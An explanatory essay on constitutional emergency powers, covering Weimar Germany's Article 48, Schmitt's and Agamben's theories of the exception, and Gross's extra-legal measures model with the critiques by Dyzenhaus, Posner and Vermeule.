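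The article failed two of Rossiter's criteria as soon as it came into force. The president and his cabinet decided whether an emergency existed and also exercised the emergency powers. The article also set no date or procedure for ending emergency measures. Most of the drafters expected a loyal democrat to hold the presidency. One delegate, Dr. Cohn of the Independent Socialists, warned them against relying on this, but they were writing amid uprisings and near-anarchy, and they wanted a strong executive.

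At first the weaknesses did limited harm. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than 130 times in about five years, at first mainly against insurrections. When the government of Saxony-Gotha tried to set up a soviet in 1920, the national government sent a commissioner who ruled the state with dictatorial powers. He held new elections and was withdrawn once constitutional government was working again, and his emergency measures were annulled. This was close to the complete return that Rossiter wanted. Rossiter admits, however, that some of Ebert's measures were far too strong for the disorder they were meant to end. Ebert's measures also fell more heavily on the left than on the right, partly because the army sympathised with the right.

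In October 1922 Ebert and his chancellor used Article 48 to ban speculation in foreign currencies. Until then they had treated it as a power to suppress violence, but now they were using it to make economic law. Few people objected, and the economy recovered after 1924. From 1925 until July 1930, governments used the article only to revoke Ebert's old decrees. The Reichstag could most easily have passed the missing law during those years, but the question no longer received much attention.

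The decisive break came in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget by 256 votes to 193 and he enacted it the same day by decree under Article 48. The Reichstag then voted 236 to 221 to demand that the decrees be revoked. They were revoked, but the president also dissolved the Reichstag, and on 26 July the government reissued the decrees in much the same form. The Reichstag's power to end emergency measures was now very weak, because the president could dissolve it whenever it used that power. In practice the people who held the emergency powers could decide to keep them, which the ninth criterion forbids. The French law of 1878 had at least partly dealt with this danger by restricting what the president could do while the lower house was dissolved.

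In the election that September the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77. About a third of the members now wanted to destroy the parliamentary system. The Social Democrats kept Brüning in office but would not vote for his programme, so he continued to govern by decree. Over fourteen months in 1931 and 1932 the Reichstag passed two statutes, while the government issued about sixty decrees under Article 48. Temporary powers had become the ordinary way of making law, but they had not clearly outlasted the crisis, because the depression was still going on. Rossiter's tenth criterion is of little use when a crisis continues.

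Germany failed to meet several more of the criteria in 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg withdrew his support from Brüning, who still had a majority, and appointed Franz von Papen. Stresemann's cabinet in 1923 had included members of every party loyal to the republic, but Papen's answered only to the president. On 20 July Papen used Article 48 to remove the Social Democratic government of Prussia, the largest German state. He blamed it for street violence that he had helped to cause by lifting Brüning's ban on the Nazi storm troops. The measure was neither necessary nor meant to restore the previous order. Germany's highest constitutional court let him run Prussia temporarily but ruled that he could not replace its representatives in the upper house of the national parliament. In September the Reichstag voted no confidence in him by 513 to 32, but he had already produced an order dissolving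 it, so he remained in office and nobody could effectively hold him responsible.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. After an arsonist burned the parliament building the next month, Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to issue an emergency decree. According to the Parliament of Australia, the decree suspended the constitution and restricted the press and the right of assembly. In March a new Reichstag passed an enabling act giving Hitler full power to legislate by decree, and Germany did not return to the previous order.

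Rossiter thinks the Reichstag should have had to approve each emergency measure, which would have forced the president to keep it in session. He concedes that this rule might have prevented some of Ebert's successes. It would also have depended on a Reichstag willing to protect the republic, which Germany did not have by the end. Rossiter therefore warns against blaming Article 48 alone, though the faults written into it in 1919 explain why it was so easy to misuse. Those faults mattered little under Ebert, who wanted the republic to survive, but became serious under Papen, who did not.

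### Objections

One objection is that the term "constitutional dictatorship" makes dictatorship sound respectable when it should help restrain it. A president who hears that great democrats have all been dictators in a crisis may overlook the constitutional limits. FindLaw's *presidential powers in times of emergency* describes the difference between a constitutional dictator and a strong president as "remarkably thin, if not non-existent", and calls the United States fortunate in its crisis presidents. Rossiter himself came to regret the term. In a 1962 preface, he said that, given another chance, he would probably use it only for martial law and the state of siege. That would have been an improvement, since his original usage covered both price controls and military courts.

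The best defence of the term "constitutional dictatorship" is that it can draw attention to unchecked power as well as justify it. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, which shares its main title with Rossiter's book, Levinson and Balkin define such a dictatorship as a system that lets a person or institution make binding decisions and apply them without timely legal checks. They find elements of one in the modern American presidency. On this definition, calling an office a dictatorship means that nobody can stop its holder in time, even if a law created the office.

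A more serious objection is that Rossiter assumes normal government will return. William Quirk raised it in November 2001, in his introduction to a reprint of Rossiter's book. American officials were then describing the war on terrorism as a conflict with no foreseeable end, and Quirk pointed out that most of Rossiter's criteria cannot be met in an open-ended emergency. Rossiter himself wrote that no democracy had gone through a thorough constitutional dictatorship without some permanent change to its government, and he noted in 1948 that the United States was still under a general state of emergency dating from before Pearl Harbor.

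Rossiter answers that the principle remains valid however often governments violate it. This is unconvincing, because a country has little reason to trust a principle that no failure can count against. The third criterion suggests a better answer. A government that cannot say how its emergency powers will end has not met the conditions for receiving them, so an endless crisis is a reason to refuse open-ended powers. Parliament could still grant narrower powers for a fixed period and make the government ask again when it ends, as later constitutions with stronger legislative control tend to do.

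Lazar (2013), in *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night*, also responds to the fear that temporary powers will become permanent, by distinguishing the legitimacy of such power from the danger of using it. The Romans accepted the dictatorship as a legitimate part of their government but were still cautious with it. A democracy could similarly admit that it may need emergency powers and still treat every request for them with suspicion. But if the Romans' caution depended on *fides*, as van den Berge's account suggests, a country would already need to have that caution because it could not create it by law.

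The Roman model is difficult to apply to the United States. *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (Rudenstine, 2013) reassesses Rossiter's book, and its title links the book's ancient model to a presidency that has outgrown its checks. A Roman dictator was usually a private citizen whom someone else chose for a stated task, and he left office when the task was over. An American president already commands the armed forces, often declares the emergency himself, and remains president when it ends. Rossiter saw the danger and trusted a prime minister's cabinet more than a president in a crisis, but he still described the presidency as an ideal basis for constitutional dictatorship. His second and ninth criteria give Congress good grounds for refusing to let a president both declare an emergency and decide when it is over, although a president could cite Rossiter's admiration for Lincoln to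 justify doing both.

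## Schmitt and Agamben on the exception

Rossiter assumed that a constitution can grant emergency powers and later take them back. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), who wrote his best-known works under the Weimar Republic, thought this was impossible in the most extreme crises. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

Schmitt reserved the term "exception" for a danger so extreme that the state suspends its entire legal order to meet it. Canada's flood would not qualify, because a statute already provides for it.

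### The argument in four steps

Schmitt's first premise is that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. A law on debts depends on open courts, intact bank records and bailiffs who can cross the city. If rival armies hold different districts, the law may still be valid, but nobody can apply it as its drafters intended. Schmitt wrote that no norm is "applicable to chaos", so somebody has to secure order before the law can work.

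Schmitt's second premise is that no rule can specify in advance when the normal situation has ended. Locke had already said that legislators cannot foresee every accident. Schmitt added that broad wording does not solve the problem. A constitution may refer to "a danger to the existence of the state", but someone must still decide whether a particular general strike is such a danger. He thought a constitution can at most name the person who may act.

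Everyone in a political conflict claims to want public safety and the general good, but they disagree about what these require. A military bureaucracy, a city run by merchants and a radical party would each count different things as disorder. The rules do not settle the disagreement, so someone has to settle it by authority.

Schmitt concluded that the sovereign is whoever decides whether an extreme emergency exists, what to do about it and whether normal conditions have returned. He took from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, the idea that this power is indivisible. Bodin had argued that if a prince needed the consent of a senate or the people to suspend a law, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes they would, which Bodin considered absurd. Schmitt's sovereign stands outside the ordinary law because he can suspend it, but he still belongs to the legal order because that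 order depends on his decision.

Locke also let a ruler act against the law, but he thought the ruler could be wrong and that the people could then resist him. Schmitt offered no legal standard by which the sovereign's decision could be mistaken.

### Two kinds of dictatorship

Schmitt published a history of dictatorship in 1921 and summarised its main distinction, between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship, in a 1926 article that Endnotes publishes in English. A commissarial dictator holds office under an existing constitution and sets some laws aside so that the constitution can function again. Rome's Cincinnatus is the standard example. A sovereign dictator governs after the old constitution has gone and before a new one is in force, and his task is to bring about the new order.

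Schmitt's usual examples of sovereign dictatorship were elected assemblies, including the one that governed Germany in 1919 while it wrote the Weimar constitution. But he recognised that a revolutionary party could fill the same role. It would claim to act on the people's true will and promise to hold power only until the people could express that will freely. The party itself would decide when that time had come.

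Schmitt used this idea to connect sovereignty with democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he thought a sovereign dictator exercises the people's power to give themselves a constitution. But with one constitution gone and the next not yet in force, the people have no procedure for authorising anyone to act for them, so almost anyone with enough soldiers could claim to be exercising that power.

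Schmitt's distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship helps in judging a crisis government, because it draws attention to whether the government means to restore the constitution or replace it. The distinction is harder to apply at the start of a crisis, when both kinds of dictator may issue the same orders. Schmitt classed the German president's powers under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution as commissarial, since the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. Yet the Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 rested on that article, and Hitler used the decree to help destroy the constitution.

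### Schmitt's politics

Schmitt was hostile to liberal democracy long before 1933. In 1923 he attacked the legitimacy of parliamentary government, and in 1927 he argued that all true politics rests on a distinction between friends and enemies, groups that are prepared to kill each other if necessary. In 1932 he proposed denying parties that opposed the constitution an equal chance to win power, and he wanted President Hindenburg to use his emergency powers fully. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, presents this as an effort to save the republic from the Nazis and the Communists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Schmitt's defence of the constitution in these years was at times barely distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one.

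After Hitler took power, Schmitt served the regime. He wrote a treatise that tried to give the one-party state a constitutional form, defended Hitler's killings of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. For the 1934 edition of *Political Theology* he cut favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish. He lost his influence in 1936, after academic rivals attacked him as an opportunist. Strong notes in a foreword to the English edition that Schmitt later said he "renounced the devil" in 1936. He never showed much remorse, and he did not hold a university post after the war.

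Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's theory led him to support the Nazis. Some, including Schwab, attribute his conduct mainly to ambition and think his Weimar writings can be judged separately from it. Others, such as David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, find in those writings an anti-liberal view of law that disposed him to support the Nazis.

Schmitt's first two premises are fairly easy to separate from his politics, since a committed democrat can accept that courts need some order and that legislators cannot foresee every danger. But his last step, that one undivided authority must take over when the rules do not cover a crisis, does not follow, because several institutions could share the decision. Schmitt's preference for a single decision-maker came from Bodin and from his own distrust of divided government. It also left him without a legal objection in February 1933, when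 Hindenburg, the man he had wanted to decide, signed the decree that Hitler asked for.

### Agamben on the exception as a way of governing

In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that twentieth-century governments turned the exception from a provisional measure into a normal technique of government. Executives increasingly made law by decree and had parliaments ratify it later. His description includes cases where they declared no emergency. His most extreme case is again the decree of February 1933. Nobody ever revoked it, so he describes the Third Reich as a twelve-year state of exception.

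Agamben's main recent example is President George W. Bush's order of 13 November 2001, which allowed the indefinite detention and military trial of non-citizens suspected of terrorism. The Patriot Act, passed a few weeks earlier, had at least required the government to charge or expel such suspects within seven days. Agamben argues that the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay had no legal status, because the government treated them neither as prisoners of war nor as people accused of a crime.

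Agamben describes such places as zones in which the law is in force but does not apply. He means that a legal protection remains valid, because nobody has repealed it, but officials do not act on it, while orders that are not laws bind people as if they were. Lawyers have long used the phrase "force of law" for executive decrees with the effect of a statute, and Agamben calls what is left in the exception a "force of law without law". John Merryman's detention in 1861 gives some idea of this, since habeas corpus was still in the Constitution but did not help him.

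Agamben traces this condition to the Roman *iustitium*, a suspension of the law after the Senate declared a grave disturbance. It freed magistrates from legal restraints, above all the ban on executing a citizen without a judgement by the people. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed someone during a *iustitium* could stand trial for it afterwards. Agamben thinks the usual categories don't apply, because the magistrate was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it.

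This account also undermines Schmitt's justification for suspending the law, which was that suspension could restore the conditions in which the law could apply again. A suspension that never ends cannot do that. Agamben credits the point to the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote that for the oppressed the state of exception is the rule.

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough test of how common formal exceptions are. Antal (2025), in *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics*, reports a study by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg of about 106 countries' responses up to mid-July 2020. About 52 percent relied on legislation, while 40 percent declared a constitutional emergency. Fewer than half of the countries with detailed constitutional emergency provisions used them. Bjørnskov and Voigt's count for May 2020 suggests a somewhat higher share, so the result depends on which countries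 and declarations researchers include. Antal himself thinks authoritarian populists increasingly govern through the permanent exceptions that Agamben describes.

Agamben could reply that a statute can normalise emergency rule as well as a declaration can. That is sometimes true, but if declared emergencies, undeclared emergencies and ordinary statutes can all count as evidence for his claim, it is unclear what would count against it. He also overstated how completely Guantánamo lay beyond the law. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prisoners there could challenge their detention through habeas corpus, though some had been held there for six years by then.

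### Objections to the premises

Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), rejects the clean break between normal and exceptional situations on which Schmitt's first premise depends. Governments limit rights every day for the sake of order, for instance when they inspect restaurants or take land for a road. In an emergency, the danger is more urgent and affects more people, so officials may be justified in limiting rights further. But those rights still count, and officials remain accountable for how they treat them.

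Lazar also doubts that an uncertain definition of emergency means we need a sovereign to decide what counts as one. She compares recognising an emergency to diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Some cases are borderline, but people can often reach the same conclusion independently. Citizens also disagree about what equality means, and nobody demands a sovereign to settle that.

Schmitt could answer that we learn little from restaurant inspections about a capital under bombardment. Lazar's account is indeed less convincing when the courts cannot sit and nobody can enforce their orders. But if the exception covers only a collapse on that scale, it does not describe most of the emergencies in which governments claim extra powers, and it is a poor guide to who holds power in a state that is still working.

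In a later chapter in a volume edited by Gary Gerstle and Joel Isaac, Lazar adds that the law still applies when leaders break it. American leaders have violated rights in emergencies and escaped punishment, but this did not make their actions lawful. She thinks that constant talk of a state of exception can help to create one by persuading people that the rule of law is a sham. Her own account is vulnerable to the same loss of faith, because it relies on citizens to bring cases and vote out leaders who abuse their powers. She accepts that badly handled emergencies can destroy the civic commitment that makes citizens do so.

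Scheppele's evidence bears on the second premise because it suggests that governments still act through law when legislators have failed to foresee a crisis. *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* (Scheppele, 2023) analyses case studies of emergency rule that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, prepared in the early 1980s. Scheppele found that governments produced immense quantities of law, because a leader who wants a state to change course quickly has to give its officials new instructions, and those usually take the form of law. Governments also introduced emergency powers over weeks, months or even years, which makes it difficult to identify a single moment at which a sovereign decided.

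She found that most of these emergencies followed a similar course. Power moved to the executive, and soldiers took over civilian tasks. Governments then shortened legal procedures, detained people without trial, banned meetings and restricted speech. They kept more of their own activity secret and watched the population more closely. Some eventually attacked supposed enemies pre-emptively. Many of the laws stayed in force after the danger had passed. In 1962, Colombia's parliament made permanent all the emergency decrees issued between 1949 and 1958. In 1967, Greece's rulers used emergency laws written for 1946 to 1950, though these conflicted with the constitution adopted in between.

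Scheppele agrees with Agamben that temporary powers often become normal ones, but she disagrees about how it happens. Agamben would say that many of these decrees had the force of law without being law. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a written decree has an author and a date, and lawyers can challenge it in court or campaign for its repeal. They can do much less about a legal void. Her cases were mostly severe, though, and may reveal little about how governments respond to floods.

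In *Emergencies in Public Law*, Loevy also finds leaders making law in emergencies. She begins with the film *Lincoln*, in which the president wants Congress to pass the amendment abolishing slavery before the Civil War ends, because he fears courts will later overturn his wartime proclamation. Bush similarly sought support from Congress and his own legal advisers for detention and surveillance. Both men expected other institutions to challenge them and did not act as if their own decisions had settled the matter.

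Legal theorists object to the final step by pointing to norms of competence, the rules that determine who may decide something. The law may be unable to settle in advance whether a particular uprising will justify an emergency, but it can still require the cabinet to decide first and the legislature to agree, and allow a court to review the result. One of these bodies may make the final decision on a given question, and may get it wrong, without being above the law. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus defends the broader view that law can continue to guide a state under great stress.

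### Who is sovereign when three bodies decide?

Suppose a constitution lets the cabinet declare an emergency, but the declaration lapses after three days unless the legislature approves it. A constitutional court can review the declaration and every measure taken under it. After armed groups seize several towns, the cabinet declares an emergency and the legislature approves it. The court upholds a curfew but strikes down a ban on newspapers.

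None of these institutions is clearly sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because none can conclusively decide both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The cabinet acted first, but its declaration would have lapsed without the legislature's consent. The legislature could refuse that consent, but it could not declare the emergency or command the troops. The court made the final decision on the newspapers, but only because somebody brought a case.

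Schmitt conceded that arrangements of this kind, with mutual controls, time limits and lists of permitted powers, would make the question of sovereignty less significant, but he denied that they would eliminate it. He could still look for the sovereign outside the three institutions, perhaps in the people, who have the power to make a constitution. But the people did not decide that this uprising was an emergency, and they act as sovereign in his sense only when they replace the constitution.

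The other candidate for sovereign is whoever would prevail if the three bodies came into conflict. Schmitt thought someone could be sovereign without legal recognition, so long as he could actually suspend the law. South Korea came close to testing this in December 2024, when President Yoon decided on the exception by declaring martial law, but the declaration failed. If sovereignty belongs to whoever prevails, the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly may have had as good a claim to it as anyone, since they did little to enforce his orders.

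On that reading, Schmitt's definition identifies the sovereign only once the struggle is over. An officer that night could not have used it to decide whether to obey the president or let the members through, but could have used the constitution, because it gave the Assembly the right to demand an end to martial law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many Western democracies perhaps nobody could successfully suspend the whole legal order. Such countries might cope badly with an extreme crisis, but it is implausible that they have no legal order now.

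Dividing the decision among institutions does much less to address Agamben's worry that emergencies become permanent. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, can renew the state of emergency each year, and the Supreme Court has limited the use of emergency regulations. Yet according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*, renewal has become routine, and governments use emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security.

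## Whether emergency action should stay inside the law

Oren Gross also fears that emergencies become permanent. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he therefore argues that when a government has to do something terrible to protect the public, it may do less lasting damage by openly breaking the law than by changing the law to permit it. He was writing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had wars, rebellions and terrorism in mind rather than floods or economic crises.

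### Business as usual, and accommodation

Gross starts from two models that keep emergency action inside the constitution. Under the first, "business as usual", a government has the same powers in a crisis as at any other time, so no leader can gain power by announcing an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court took this view in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), declaring that the Constitution applies equally in war and in peace.

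He thinks it naive or hypocritical to expect governments to behave this way in a grave crisis. Officers of Israel's General Security Service, for example, used force on suspected Palestinian terrorists although the law did not allow it. The Landau Commission, which investigated the service in 1987, warned that a state would be hypocritical if it proclaimed the rule of law but ignored such conduct. People who repeatedly see officials break the rules in a crisis may also stop taking the rules seriously at other times.

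Gross uses the term "accommodation" for adjusting the law to a crisis so that the government can respond without breaking it. Courts can interpret a right more narrowly, legislatures can amend ordinary statutes or pass special ones, and the executive can claim that the constitution already gives it emergency powers. Canada's Emergencies Act is an example of accommodation. Gross grants that accommodation is flexible, but he thinks governments can manipulate it too easily. Judges rarely block the government during an emergency, so it can usually find or make a law that allows what it already wants to do.

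The police chief who drags a family from their house after a dam fails would fare differently under each model. Under business as usual, she has broken the law, and the emergency doesn't change that. Under accommodation, the legislature would give the police the power to remove people from their homes in a crisis. The next chief would be acting lawfully, but officers might also use the power years later to clear a protest camp.

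### How emergency measures become ordinary ones

Both models rest on what Gross calls the assumption of separation, the belief that a country can keep emergencies apart from normal times and emergency rules apart from ordinary law. He thinks the history of emergency measures becoming normal shows that this belief is false.

In 1988 the British government restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland. Ministers said terrorists were abusing the right, but the restriction covered every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales, again for all suspects. Many opponents of the 1994 law had not objected to the earlier one, and Gross thinks this made it much harder for them to argue that a fundamental right was at stake.

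One way this happens is that officials facing a new crisis start from the powers they used in the last one and ask for something stronger. The older powers then seem moderate. Gross compares this to a patient who needs increasing doses of a drug to get the same relief.

People also get used to emergency powers. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations close to martial law, and Jewish lawyers there denounced them. Israel inherited the regulations in 1948, and Gross found them still almost entirely in force half a century later. Menachem Begin called them Nazi, tyrannical and immoral in 1951 as opposition leader, but when he was prime minister his government declared that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Officials who are used to such powers also find new uses for them. Since 1974 Israeli governments have routinely used another emergency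 power, once reserved mainly for security, to deal with strikes and monetary problems.

Judicial precedents can outlast the emergency too. The same constitutional rules on searches and confessions usually protect suspected terrorists and suspected burglars, so a court that relaxes a rule in a terrorism case also relaxes it for burglary cases.

New institutions have a similar effect. In November 2002, Congress responded to the September 11 attacks by approving the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, the largest reorganisation of the American government in fifty years. Gross accepts that executives have also grown for other reasons, such as the complexity of modern society.

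These cases show that emergency measures can become permanent, but not how often they do. Gross collected examples of powers that survived, and historians have much less to notice when a power lapses on time, as Stresemann's did in 1923.

### The extra-legal measures model

Gross builds his alternative on three premises:

1. Emergencies call for extraordinary responses from governments.
2. Constitutional arguments have not greatly restrained governments that needed to respond to an emergency.
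3. Measures that a government uses in an emergency will probably seep into the legal system and remain there after the crisis.

A strict law will not stop the government if the second premise is true, and a flexible law will let the emergency measure become permanent if the third is true. Gross therefore proposes to leave the law as it is and let officials break it in extreme cases, provided they admit it and submit to the public's judgement. He calls these acts extra-legal measures.

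Gross's main example is a ticking bomb case, in which the police are holding a woman who they are certain has planted a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. It may go off at any moment and kill thousands of people, there may be no time to evacuate, and she will not say where it is. The investigators are certain that only torture will make her talk, and confident that she will then tell the truth. Gross predicts that they will torture her whether or not the law allows it.

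Afterwards the police would probably deny it, say it fell short of torture, or claim that necessity made it lawful. They might also have asked a judge beforehand for a "torture warrant", an idea associated with the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz. Gross objects to all of these because each would either hide what the police had done or make torture legal. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, partly for what it expresses about human dignity.

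On his model, the investigators must say openly that they broke the law and explain why. The public then decides what happens to them, directly or through its institutions. If it rejects what they did, they may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. It can instead ratify their actions. The legislature might pass an act of indemnity, prosecutors might decline to bring charges, a jury might refuse to convict, or a president might grant a pardon. Voters might re-elect a leader who had personally authorised the torture, after a campaign in which it was a major issue. Ratification can excuse the officials without making their act lawful, though the public may also change the law.

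Gross borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to explain how an act can be both necessary and wrong. The "obvious question" is what to do, and he answers it by asking what will bring the greatest good to the greatest number. The "tragic question" is whether any available choice is free from serious moral wrong. The investigators may answer the obvious question correctly by torturing the woman and still have wronged her. Philosophers call this dirty hands. Gross argues that the good result does not settle what should happen to the investigators, so the public has to consider that separately.

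Investigators in the ticking-bomb case have a certainty that real investigators hardly ever have. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, calls such cases overly simplistic and unlikely to occur. Gross admits that every element of the story is open to challenge, and expects people to raise these doubts when they decide whether to ratify what the investigators did. But the investigators have to act before that debate. If they have arrested the wrong woman, they will have tortured an innocent person, and a later vote cannot undo that.

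### Why officials should not know the verdict in advance

Gross wants officials to be unsure whether they will be pardoned or punished, so that they break the law only when they think the danger is worth risking their careers and perhaps their liberty. An investigator who is sure of a pardon has little reason to hesitate, and one who is sure of a long prison sentence may let the bomb go off. Officials should be less confident of ratification the more important the right they violate. They must also expect to explain themselves in public, which should discourage them from acting for reasons they could not admit. A domestic pardon would not fully protect an official who tortured someone, because international law bans torture absolutely and foreign courts may also take up the case.

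*Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2008), a later chapter in which Gross answers some of his critics, opens with a quotation suggesting that the burden on officials is meant to be so heavy that they would accept it only in extraordinary circumstances.

But uncertainty will deter some officials more than others. A conscientious officer may hold back when she ought to act, while a popular president who expects the voters to forgive anything may not hesitate. The threat of punishment also has to be real. In the United States, people can sue federal officials personally for some violations of the Constitution, which ought to make those officials careful, but Gross concedes that the government now pays the damages almost automatically. If officials come to expect indemnity in emergencies as well, they will face little uncertainty.

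### What Gross takes from Locke and Jefferson

Locke also thought that a ruler might have to act against the law, but Gross believes Locke made this too easy. On Gross's reading of Locke, the people consent in advance, and only by implication, to whatever the ruler does for the public good. A ruler who uses prerogative well needs no approval afterwards, and the people's only remedy against one who uses it badly is to revolt. Gross would require the public to explicitly approve each act after the fact. The public could then reject an act without revolting, and an official could not escape liability merely by showing that she meant well.

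He takes this requirement from Thomas Jefferson. In 1803 Jefferson bought Louisiana from France, although he believed the Constitution gave the federal government no power to acquire territory. He wrote that Congress should ratify the purchase, pay for it and then rely on the country's approval. He compared himself to a guardian who makes an unauthorised but profitable deal for a child. When the child grows up, the guardian can say only that he acted for the child's good, and the child is free to disown the deal.

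In 1807, after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake*, Jefferson bought munitions with money that Congress, then in recess, had not appropriated. When Congress returned, he asked it to approve the spending. Gross finds three conditions for acting outside the law in Jefferson's writings: the situation must be extreme, the official must act for the good of the country, and the people or their representatives must approve the act afterwards. Jefferson distrusted strong executives, and accepting occasional illegality let him avoid giving the president broad emergency powers permanently.

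The Louisiana Purchase is an awkward precedent for emergency action because it was mainly an opportunity that might not last. Jefferson also admitted only in a private letter, not to the public, that he had exceeded the Constitution, and Gross acknowledges that Jefferson may not have met his own standard.

In Captain George Little's case, the illegal act and its ratification were more clearly separate. During hostilities with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well, and Little captured a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, under that order. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807, with interest. Gross points out that Little could not have counted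 on this. But Little was obeying a presidential order and had not announced that he was breaking the law, so his case is weak evidence about whether officials will confess.

### Dyzenhaus on acting without legal authority

Dyzenhaus argues that officials have no authority outside the law. According to McCardle, Dyzenhaus's *Schmitt v. Dicey* (2006) relies on the "identity thesis" of the jurist Hans Kelsen, which holds that the state consists entirely of law. A police officer can arrest someone on the state's behalf only because a legal rule gives her the power. An investigator who illegally tortures a suspect, even in a police station, is therefore committing a crime as a private person and not acting for the state.

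Dyzenhaus distinguishes two ways a government can escape legal control while appearing to have the law on its side. In a legal black hole, the law places no constraints on officials. A statute might, for instance, let a minister detain people and bar every court from hearing their complaints. In a grey hole, some constraints exist, but they are so weak that officials can do almost whatever they want. The detainee may have a hearing, but the judge may not see the evidence and must accept the minister's word that the detainee is dangerous. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes more harmful because the hearing makes the detention look lawful without protecting the detainee.

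Critics have accused Gross of putting officials in a legal black hole, where no rule forbids what they do. The charge is partly unfair, because the ban on torture still applies to Gross's investigators and a court can convict them under it. But under Gross's model, officials also know beforehand that they may break the law in an extreme case. If governments trained their officers on this basis, "break the law when you must, then confess" would itself begin to work as a rather permissive rule.

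Gross and Dyzenhaus agree more about grey holes. Both object when a court accommodates an emergency by stretching a right until it permits whatever the government has done. Gross thinks his model would relieve the pressure on judges to do this, because they could enforce rights strictly, knowing that officials might still act illegally if the danger were great enough. Dyzenhaus wants judges, legislators and the executive to cooperate in keeping emergency action under meaningful legal control. Loevy, in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, notes that this would take institutional experiments and a less rigid view of the separation of powers. For example, a tribunal might let security-cleared lawyers test secret evidence on a detainee's behalf.

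The history of emergencies only modestly supports this hope. In *Legality in a time of emergency* (2009), the opening chapter of his book, Dyzenhaus concedes that judges' record of enforcing the rule of law in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". He could fairly answer that this record is a reason to design better procedures. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule doubts that any design would be enough. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), he argues that black and grey holes are unavoidable in American administrative law, because its statutes exempt some military functions and use flexible standards, such as reasonableness, which judges relax in a crisis.

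### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the real restraint

Vermeule and Eric Posner do not find this alarming. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they treat liberty and security as goods that a government must trade off, and they argue that judges should generally defer to the executive on that tradeoff in an emergency. McCardle reports Stephen Holmes's objection that more of one need not mean less of the other. Protecting liberty can make a country safer, for example by keeping up morale at home.

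In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule claim that politics restrains a modern president much more than law does. Congress has delegated broad powers to him and usually knows less than he does about a crisis, and courts tend to rule late and cautiously. But a president has to win elections, keep his party's support and persuade the public to trust him. He may therefore limit himself to show good faith, for instance by appointing members of the other party or setting up an independent inquiry. If this is right, the public can restrain officials without caring much whether they broke the law.

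Gross agrees that political judgement is ultimately the strongest restraint, but his model depends on the people making that judgement caring about legality. In it, officials hesitate because they know they are about to break the law and that the public will care. Mark Tushnet, whose position Loevy places near Gross's, gives up the legal consequences altogether and relies on active citizens and ordinary politics.

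President Truman returned the steel mills in 1952 because a court told him to, which seems to count against both Gross's second premise and Posner and Vermeule's account. They could reply that Truman was too unpopular to defy the Court. Law and politics are harder to separate in the case of South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon failed largely because citizens resisted and soldiers held back, but the National Assembly also had a constitutional right to demand an end to martial law. Without that rule, the people resisting him might not have agreed on what would end the emergency. Law and politics evidently restrain leaders together more often than either theory allows.

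### Whether officials will confess

According to Loevy, one of the strongest criticisms of Gross is that it is unrealistic to expect officials to admit they acted illegally. An official's confession may become the main evidence against her at trial. But lawyers can nearly always find an argument that the law allowed what she did. That argument may persuade a court, and even if it fails, she can say she acted in good faith.

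Experience supports this criticism. Even Lincoln, who asked Congress to ratify his measures, argued that they were lawful. Gross observes that presidents since have invariably preferred to claim that the Constitution gives them emergency powers. Officials also take much emergency action in secret, and those who expect it to stay secret have even less reason to disclose it.

A legislature could encourage officials who break the law in an emergency to report themselves promptly by promising them a lighter penalty. But the promise would reduce the uncertainty about punishment that is supposed to deter them from breaking the law. It would also be a legal rule about how to break the law, so the law would end up providing for emergencies, which acting outside it was meant to avoid.

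### Whether a frightened public will judge fairly

Gross himself gives good reasons to doubt the public's judgement. He draws on psychological research to explain why governments overreact, and the biases he describes affect the voters who ratify an illegal act as well as the officials who committed it. People think an attack is more likely when they can easily picture one, as they could after September 2001. If an outcome is terrible enough, they may ignore how improbable it is. They also tend to undervalue future losses, such as the gradual weakening of a right.

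He answers that ratification comes later, when the legislature can review what happened without the pressure of the crisis. This works reasonably well for a crisis that ends quickly, such as a bomb threat, but badly for a campaign against terrorism with no foreseeable end, because voters may still be afraid when they judge what was done.

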